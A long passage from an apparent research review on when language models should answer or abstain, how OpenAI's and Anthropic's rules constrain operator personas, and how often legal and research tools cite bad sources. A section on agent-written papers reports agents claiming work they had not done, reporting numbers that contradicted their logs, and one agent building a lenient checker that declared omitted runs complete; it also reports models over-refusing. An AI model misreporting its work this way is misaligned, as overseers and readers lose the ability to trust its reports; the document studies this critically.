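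Using the wrong version lowers the score, whether that version is too cautious or not cautious enough. Scored at L = 10, the version trained with no penalty gets −0.20 per question, which is worse than not answering, while the version trained at 10 gets 0.39. When errors carry no penalty, the version trained at 10 gets 0.64 and the version trained with no penalty gets 0.89. The match needn't be exact, since versions trained at a neighbouring penalty did slightly better at two of the five penalties.

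Logic puzzles gave some evidence that the models were learning which problems to skip. Partway through training at L = 10, a smaller model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. It later went back to answering about 90% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. But the L = 10 version also answered "I don't know" in 72% of attempts at one puzzle that the no-penalty version solved every time, and at L = 20 the model stopped answering altogether.

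To avoid training a separate model for each penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all five, stating the current penalty in each prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. The single model had mostly learned to behave as if the average penalty, 3.6, always applied, and a model trained only on that average did slightly better.

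*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found a similar problem with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. After training, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about two points. The reduction was the same size in a version whose training rewards had ignored the stated threshold. The paper points to a possible cause. In this kind of training, the model learns from how each response scores against the others for the same question. If all eight responses are answers, raising the threshold lowers their scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The threshold affects learning only when some responses are answers and others are abstentions.

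This is discouraging for developers who specify a role only in a system prompt. The single model had seen the same penalties in the same format throughout training, yet it covered less than a quarter of the range achieved by training separate models. A role description is vaguer than a number, and the developer may never have trained the model to connect it with a threshold. However, this evidence comes from one small model on mathematics, and Mohamadi and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved rather than unsolvable. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested made better use of a stated penalty.

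A product can also use separately trained versions in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing the question to a less cautious one only if the first abstains. On MATH, stopping after the two most cautious versions gave 82.6% correct and 5.4% wrong, while running through all five gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong. A company could therefore run a legal tool and a chatbot on the same set of models and stop the sequence earlier for the legal tool.

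### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A product can also let the model answer everything and use ordinary software to filter the answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a version of this for comparison. They trained one model to report calibrated confidence with each answer, then discarded answers whose confidence was below the threshold. At L = 1, this nearly matched the model trained for that penalty. At L = 10, it made about as many errors as the model trained for that penalty, but gave only 42.7% correct answers, compared with that model's 62.9%. One model can therefore serve both products, but the high-stakes product gets about a third fewer correct answers than it would from a model trained for its penalty.

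*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate answer selector. Qwen3-14B wrote a short answer and three variants for each of 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. A copy of the model with a small set of added weights then learned from those 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was correct. Another 500 questions were used to convert its scores into calibrated probabilities. The product shows an answer only if the selector's probability is above the threshold. The paper compared the selector with a filter that takes less compute, which prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and calibrates the reply.

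Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. When the same model was given the threshold in its prompt instead, it answered 79.4% of questions and got 42.9% of those wrong.

Nearly all the extra coverage came at the higher threshold, where the old filter let through only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector let through about 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. At the 0.65 threshold, coverage hardly changed, but the share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. So a better selector matters most to the product with the strictest standard, which would otherwise give almost no answers.

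The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. It beat the old filter on average but still scored below a product that always abstains. At the 0.85 threshold, 33.8% of its answers were wrong, though that threshold should keep errors to about 15%. Strict automatic grading accounts for part of this, because it rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. After a person reviewed some of the answers, the score was just below zero, but too close to be sure it was negative. Even so, the result fits what Kotte and Moon found when they moved thresholds between datasets.

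Within those limits, a company can change the product's behaviour by raising the number from, say, 0.65 to 0.85, without retraining the model or rewording a prompt.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on UtilityBench and scored how useful each model's mix of answers and refusals was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They again penalized each needless refusal by 2 points.

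GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. It correctly declined only 62.4% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5. Sol's overall utility score was 0.730 and GPT-5's was 0.735. The gap is too small to call Sol worse, but its 14-point gain in accuracy did not raise its utility score. The benchmark has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so a product whose users rarely ask unanswerable ones would benefit more from Sol's accuracy than this score indicates.

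Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, although its accuracy on answerable questions was only 61.7%. It answered 43% of all questions, while Sol answered 67%. Sol did better in low-stakes subjects and Gemini did better in high-stakes ones. Three other models had accuracies between 60.5% and 61.0% but scores from 0.748 to 0.820, so a company choosing a model for a high-stakes product would learn little from an accuracy table.

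The ranking stayed nearly the same when the penalty for refusing was between 0.5 and 4 points. It began to shift noticeably at 8 points and changed substantially from 16 upwards, in favour of models that answer more often.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it replies, raised accuracy on answerable questions in all four models tested but lowered the rate of correct refusals. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score rose from 0.699 to about 0.73, and reasoning beyond the lowest setting gave no further benefit. The scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus hardly changed. MiMo V2.5 fell from 0.748 to 0.691 because its rate of correct refusals dropped from 82% to 58%. A "deep research" mode could therefore make a research aid more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to notice when a question has no answer.

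### A role without a number

A system prompt such as "You are a legal research assistant" does not specify the penalty for an error or the downside of a refusal, so the model would have to infer both to change its threshold. None of the experiments above directly tested a role description, but three came close.

Lei and colleagues compared two added instructions in four models. One was a short hint about refusing, and the other asked the model to consider the risk of each question before answering, which is roughly what operators hope a model will do when they give it a professional role.

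| Model | No added instruction | Refusal hint | Instruction to consider the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The hint helped every model. The instruction to consider the risk led to a clear improvement in two models and almost none in the others, which suggests that these models are poor at judging stakes for themselves. If so, an operator would do better to state explicitly that the product may decline to answer than to rely on a serious-sounding job title.

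Simply permitting a model to abstain has unpredictable effects. When Zong and colleagues told models on PopQA to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. An operator who changes the underlying model but keeps the system prompt could turn a useful tool into one that refuses nearly everything. The results were less extreme when the prompt also asked for a confidence score and stated payoffs, and the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect.

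The experiment by Yamin and colleagues comes closest to testing a role with no stated stakes, because in half its cases they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. The right response in those cases was to give a probability, name any missing cost and make no decision. When asked for a direct answer before training on examples, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six managed at least 93%. So a small model given a role but no stakes will probably use whatever threshold it learned in earlier training, without flagging that the stakes are missing.

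These experiments measured whether a model answers. None varied the persona while holding the rest of the prompt fixed, so they don't show whether a warm manner, an expert persona or a demand for brief replies makes the answers less accurate. An operator can test its own product by giving the same model a few hundred questions with known answers, once under the chatbot's system prompt and once under the legal tool's, and counting the errors and abstentions under each. If the model declines the same questions under both prompts, the role hasn't changed its threshold for answering.

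## What developers' written rules allow a product to change

A model's developer decides which of the instructions in an operator's system prompt the model should follow. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic both give operators much more freedom over how an answer sounds than over whether it is honest, though their exact limits differ. These rules are goals for training. OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a target, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

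### OpenAI's levels of authority

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorted its rules by who could override them. Nobody could override a root rule, and only OpenAI could override a system rule. Developer rules, user rules and guidelines ranked below these. An operator could override a user rule only with an explicit instruction, whereas context alone could override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

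"Do not lie" was a user rule, while "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. This difference matters because a marketed role is mostly context. A model could treat "You are a cheerful companion" as a reason to hedge less, but not as permission to say something false.

An explicit instruction could permit some falsehoods. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to hide the underlying model from users. When a user asks about it, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI added that misleading people with a model's output might break its usage policies, so enforcement depends partly on its contract with the operator. The published examples of permitted lies concern a product's identity or confidential information, but read literally, the rule would also let an operator tell the model to invent case law, unless another rule, such as the root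 rules against harm and lawbreaking, prevented it.

OpenAI promised more for its own consumer products. In ChatGPT, customization was never supposed to override any rule ranked above a guideline. OpenAI encouraged outside operators to follow the same policy but didn't require it. Protection against lies therefore depended on who ran the product, regardless of its purpose.

OpenAI's rule of thumb was that the model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The model was to hedge more when it was less sure and when a mistake would do more harm. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it could answer "over 100" but not "127". If shown a blurry photo of a pill bottle, it was to ask for the medicine's name, because guessing ibuprofen and simply refusing both broke the rules. It was also to avoid giving its confidence as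 a percentage unless the operator or user asked for one, so a research aid could show numerical confidence where a chatbot used words.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice in ways that bear on fabrication. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how to handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. False premises matter because asking what the court held in *Varghese*, a nonexistent case, can prompt the model to invent a holding.

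The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its reorganization around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Another is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. Developers still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. That could help a model identify when someone using a general chatbot is preparing a court filing.

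*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the style rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its exact wording.

### Anthropic's narrower exceptions

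Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with a white lie. Anthropic says honesty comes close to being a hard constraint, one of the few rules Claude must never break, but doesn't list it as one. One reason it gives, in a passage thezvi quotes, is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves and the world.

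Honesty in this document includes calibration, so Claude should say when it doesn't know something and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. An operator can ask for short, blunt answers, but it can't have a legal assistant built on Claude present guesses as certainties, even if customers prefer confident answers.

Operators can give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain topics and have it withhold information. If Fred ran on Claude, it could decline to say which model it used, but it shouldn't deny being Claude. It could say "I can't discuss that" but not "I'm not sure", because it would know the answer. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

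Anthropic also gives Claude guidelines for particular situations and wants Claude to put them ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. A guideline on medical questions could therefore add caution but couldn't authorize a comforting falsehood.

| Setting | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and persona | Adjustable | Adjustable |
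| Topic limits | Adjustable | Adjustable, but Claude says what it can't help with |
| Caveats and hedges | Adjustable, sometimes by context alone | Wording adjustable; confidence must match what Claude believes |
| Deceiving users | Barred by default; an explicit instruction can permit some deception | An operator can't permit it |

Neither document lets operators set a confidence threshold. They can tell the model in words to abstain more often, but how much more often depends on the model.

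### When a persona claims a licence

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow a model to write things that aren't true when nobody is relying on them. In OpenAI's example, the model can invent government statistics for a user who wants them for a satirical article, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't cover lines in a role-play the user has set up, because those lines are performative.

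Suppose a companion app offers "Dr Mira", a character described as a licensed therapist. If a user writes a scene in Mira's office and another character asks how long she has practised, the answer "twelve years" is part of the story. If the user stops the story and sincerely asks, "Are you really licensed?", answering "yes" is a lie, and a made-up licence number would be a fabrication in the strict sense.

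Anthropic's rules let the operator keep Mira's name and warm manner, but Claude shouldn't claim to be licensed when a user sincerely asks. The result is less certain under OpenAI's 2025 rules. Only an explicit instruction can override "Do not lie", so describing Mira as a therapist wouldn't be enough. An instruction to tell users she is licensed would be explicit, but whether the model should follow it would depend on OpenAI's other rules and its usage policies.

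Most conversations with a companion fall between these two cases. For example, a user who knows that Mira is software, and has talked to her every evening for months, might still call her "Doctor" when asking whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant. The character is fictional but the user may act on the answer, so the answer has to meet the standard for a sincere assertion. The invented licence also makes the user more likely to believe the answer. A disclaimer at sign-up isn't enough, because the same conversation can move between fiction and real advice several times. The model has to judge each question as it comes, even if the whole product is labelled "entertainment".

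OpenAI's rule against white lies also applies to companions. When a user who has cheated asks whether his girlfriend will forgive him, the assistant should not reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you" under the 2025 text. It should sympathize but say that nobody can predict what she will do. A companion can therefore be as warm as the operator wants without inventing reassuring facts.

### A ranking without numbers

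OpenAI's 2025 text ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The short form of this ranking puts a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this short form vague, and it is compatible with almost any confidence threshold.

The two extra steps for hedged answers don't fix this. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. In casual chat, a hedged wrong answer loses 0.5 and a confident wrong one loses 1. In a legal tool, they lose 3 and 9. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking. If w is the loss from a hedged mistake and L the loss from a confident one, then

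- hedging beats abstaining when p > w/(w + 0.8)
- a confident answer beats a hedged one when p > (L − w)/(L − w + 0.2)

| Product | Abstain | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Below 38% | 38% to 71% | Above 71% |
| Legal tool | Below 79% | 79% to 97% | Above 97% |

Under the ranking, if the model is 75% sure that a case exists, the chatbot should cite it without a hedge and the legal tool should say nothing.

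OpenAI's worked examples narrow the range a little. One pair concerns MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should give it without hedging, and adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should recommend a tool that can compute it. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rules even if the model says "I believe" first. The model's chance of being right is close to 100% in the first case and close to zero in the second, so the examples don't show what it should do with a citation that is 75% likely to be real.

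In fairness to OpenAI, a single published penalty for wrong answers would suit few of the products built on its models. Operators can set their own penalty in the system prompt, but models only partly follow stated penalties.

### Answer styles that users can choose

Companies have also let users choose how careful an answer should be. In March 2023, Microsoft gave Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, three styles called "More Creative", "More Balanced" and "More Precise". Creative answers were longer and more imaginative, and precise ones were shorter and stayed closer to search results. Microsoft later renamed the product Copilot and dropped the styles when it redesigned the consumer version in October 2024.

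The selector usefully showed that the same product could answer the same question more or less cautiously. But it combined tone, length and accuracy in one control. Someone who wanted a friendly, detailed and carefully checked answer had no obvious choice, and users couldn't tell from the word "creative" how many more errors to expect.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can pick a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use, and paying users can separately choose a model and how long it thinks. OpenAI recommended o3-pro, a slower model released in 2025, for hard questions "where reliability matters more than speed". None of these controls sets how confident the model must be before it answers. More thinking can raise accuracy, but Lei and colleagues found that it can also make a model worse at declining questions that have no good answer.

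OpenAI also changes these settings itself. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by accident and restored it in February. In March it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. An update to the general model affects all its users, including litigants who may need a caveat that annoys someone planning a dinner.

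The user's plan also affects which model they get. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, free users didn't get it. Paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model. A product's marketed role can therefore stay the same while the model, and how likely it is to be right, changes.

### Advertised expertise and the terms of use

The companies' contracts distinguish between professional roles more sharply than their rules for models do. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" as a developer-level rule in the February 2025 Model Spec, so an operator could lift it. But OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A research tool for law firms can meet that condition because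 a lawyer reads the output. The same tool sold to the injured passenger would meet it only if a lawyer were involved in some other way.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 makes a similar distinction. Operators that offer legal or medical guidance to consumers must have a qualified professional review it and must disclose that AI helped produce it. Products that businesses sell to other businesses are exempt from these requirements. Both companies ask for more checking where readers are less able to do it themselves, and they make the operator responsible for it, not the model.

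Companies mostly leave users to check the output of their assistants. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat output as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic's consumer terms tell them to confirm accuracy independently. The advertising makes stronger claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and the company's release notes present GPT-5.6 Sol as a model for complex work in research and science.

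The contrast was starker at Microsoft, which launched the new Bing in February 2023 with a promise of more complete answers, while its terms that year described the chat service as being for entertainment purposes. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, lets users connect medical records and ask about test results, but the announcement itself states that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Stating the limit there is more open than leaving it to a clause in the terms, whatever legal force either has, but a user who asks what an abnormal result means may still get an answer that reads like a diagnosis.

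## How research and legal tools attach sources, and how often the sources fail

Legal and research tools usually back their answers with sources they retrieve, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A chatbot with web search retrieves pages from the open web. A citation can go wrong at any step between the question and the link.

### From the question to the link

The product first turns the question into a search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how deep-research tools, which produce long reports, write their own queries, read the results, look for gaps and search again. A poor search undermines every later step. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues gave legal tools a bar-exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash. Ask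 Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, found documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. It apparently hadn't identified the real issue, negligence, before it searched.

Next, the product fetches documents and ranks them, mostly by how closely their text resembles the query. When the same researchers asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's assistant, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. Text similarity also can't show whether a higher court has overruled an opinion, because the opinion's text doesn't change.

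The model then writes an answer from the documents, and it can still invent things. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. A model can also misread a document it has found. In a case about the online game Second Life, the court mentioned a promise by the game's maker to recognize players' intellectual property. The Westlaw tool presented that promise as the court's ruling.

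Some products may attach the links only after writing the text. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the Westlaw tool does this and leaves out any case that Westlaw has marked as no longer good law. They repeatedly saw it state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. If they are right, readers get the false statement without the flagged citation that could have warned them.

Finally, a checker may test the draft. LexisNexis advertises at least five checkpoints for every prompt, and it leaves a citation unlinked if it can't match the citation to its database. This kind of check would pass a citation to the William Luther case, because the case exists.

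Two legal research tools advertised for the same purpose tend to fail at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of the Westlaw tool's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of the Westlaw tool's. A better search engine would therefore help Lexis+ AI much more than the Westlaw tool.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the false citations in court filings into five types: a case that doesn't exist, a case name attached to another case's reference number, a wrong page, an altered quotation and a misstated holding. Their list omits outdated authority, which matters just as much to a lawyer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is never enough, because whether it supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction,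 the date, the court and the source's status.

### Testing the "hallucination-free" claim

The 17% to 33% range that writers on legal AI still quote comes from a study by Magesh and colleagues, which tested advertising claims that companies had made without publishing evidence. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, had said that its CoCounsel assistant does not make up facts, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

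The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before testing, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

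An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, a much broader category than fabrication. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
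| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | Nearly half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered most questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for one in five. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is as low as it is only because the tool so often failed to give a sourced answer.

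GPT-4, which the researchers included for comparison, hallucinated more than any of the three. But it had no search tool and was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a legal product from the benefit of search.

The makers of the legal tools objected at once to the first version of the study, which covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Thomson Reuters said in a statement that appears in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research. The Stanford team answered that Thomson Reuters had refused its requests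 for access to that product. The company then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also answered far more questions.

This dispute shows a problem with tying a standard to a product's marketed role. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't for this kind of research, but Magesh and colleagues point out that the company had marketed the underlying database for general legal research. If a maker can narrow a product's purpose after a bad result, that purpose has to be recorded before the test.

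After the second round, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of questions it rarely or never saw. The researchers had already explained that they chose hard questions because those are the ones that call for research, and they don't present 33% as the rate in everyday use. Both figures could be right for the questions tested, but outsiders can't check the 90% because only the companies know what their customers ask. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten would be inaccurate.

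LexisNexis said that its data suggested a much lower rate and that it had released a new version in late April 2024, as the tests of Lexis+ AI ended. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company also defended its slogan, writing that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations, meaning that each link leads to a real document. On that reading, the William Luther answer is consistent with the promise. Writing for Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) preferred the term "errors" because people often use "hallucination" for fabrication alone. That terminology is sensible, but it also shows how little a buyer learns from a claim to avoid hallucinations.

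Magesh and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 with the same headline rates. The answers date from March to May 2024, so the rates are for products that their makers have since changed.

### Specialised and general tools when both can search

A test of the marketed role is fairer when the general tool can search too. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test in July 2025 for its report *VLAIR* (2025). It gave 200 US legal research questions, mostly supplied by law firms, to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from.

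The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on the quality of their cited sources. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because legal products often search only their own databases. A group of lawyers working without generative AI scored below all four products on both measures.

The products also differed in what they did when a search failed. ChatGPT sometimes said that it couldn't find a particular judgment and then answered from its training, which earned it partial credit. Casetext had advertised that it would answer from its database or not at all. Awarding partial credit favours ChatGPT's approach, though that approach might not be suitable for preparing a court filing.

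Vals didn't count fabrications separately, so the six-point gap is only indirect evidence about them. The gap may also make legal products as a group look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters don't appear in the published results. Vals also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. There is little other evidence to compare with the Vals results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and test each tool at only one point in time.

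General models haven't steadily invented fewer cases either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that didn't exist, or that carried another case's name, fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The injured passenger in the *Varghese* example would probably have used one of these free defaults.

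Products sold for research, too, can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked deep-research reports from 14 models for working links, relevant pages and factual support. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual support, which got worse as the models searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. The research product did worse than an ordinary assistant with a search tool, although the underlying models also differed.

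Testers who skip dead links overstate how often citations support their claims. If 10% of links are fabricated and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all citations do.

On this evidence, tools marketed for legal work tend to have somewhat better sources but not more accurate answers, and tools marketed for research are not guaranteed to have either. The choice of documents seems to matter more than the marketing, which would explain why ChatGPT did better on recent developments and the legal products did better elsewhere.

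### Papers written by AI agents

When an AI agent does the research itself, its sources include its own experiments. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran new experiments and wrote a new paper. The instructions required every number in the new paper to match an entry in the logs.

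Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these defects, though a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the papers from the other six agents passed.

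False references played little part in these results, and outright invention seems to have been less common than the headline suggests. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. That is more like citing a real case for something it doesn't hold than inventing a case like *Varghese*. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

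The count of 114 also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the top-ranked model. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with another company's model, twice as many passed. Both judges ranked the companies' groups of agents in the same order, so the finding that some agents are much more reliable than others is better supported than the overall failure rate.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 agent runs and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion checker from the same schedule. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete despite the omissions. A citation checker can fail in the same way if it relies on the model's own list of sources instead of an independent database.

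### What a citation standard would have to check

A standard for legal tools would need to check at least that the source exists, contains the quotation, supports the claim and is still good law. A research aid could usually skip the last check but would need to trace each number to the run that produced it. A casual chatbot that cites anything could at least confirm that the source exists.

Rule-makers have begun to require some of these checks from people who file court documents. According to the UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal that would also cover quotations and holdings.

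Whether a citation exists is the easiest thing to check automatically, because software can look it up. In tests by Liu and colleagues, all but the smallest of the models they ran as search agents found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. But lookups can miss genuine citations, as a search of CourtListener, a free database, did for 132 in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A checker that can't find a citation should therefore report it as "not found" rather than "fake".

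Legal databases can also contain fake cases. When the judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in June 2023, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. A simple lookup could have found *Varghese* until they removed it within days. Both services now put warnings on decisions that discuss such citations.

Quotation matching also takes little effort once the software has the full text. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 95% of altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. The draft brief in *United States v. Farris* needed this check. *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* (Berman, 2026) recounts that a lawyer used CoCounsel to prepare the brief, which cited genuine authorities for quotations they didn't contain. But about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved in Liu and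 colleagues' tests had no usable text or no page numbers.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder, because the checker has to understand both. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. Fourteen model configurations read each passage alongside the cited text and judged whether the text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of citations that had been swapped for an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. The table gives four results for briefs.

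| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 82% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 5% |

At these rates, in a brief with 40 citations, four of them to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch about three of the four errors and wrongly flag five good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch two and wrongly flag two. When told to verify the specific page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. A maker therefore has to choose a threshold for the checker, just as it does for the model's answers.

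Another option is to certify only the easy cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for research papers that uses fixed rules instead of a language model to test whether the words around a number identify the right experiment. Reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, or 92%. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. Software like this can reduce a reviewer's workload, but treating everything it can't verify as false would discard more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

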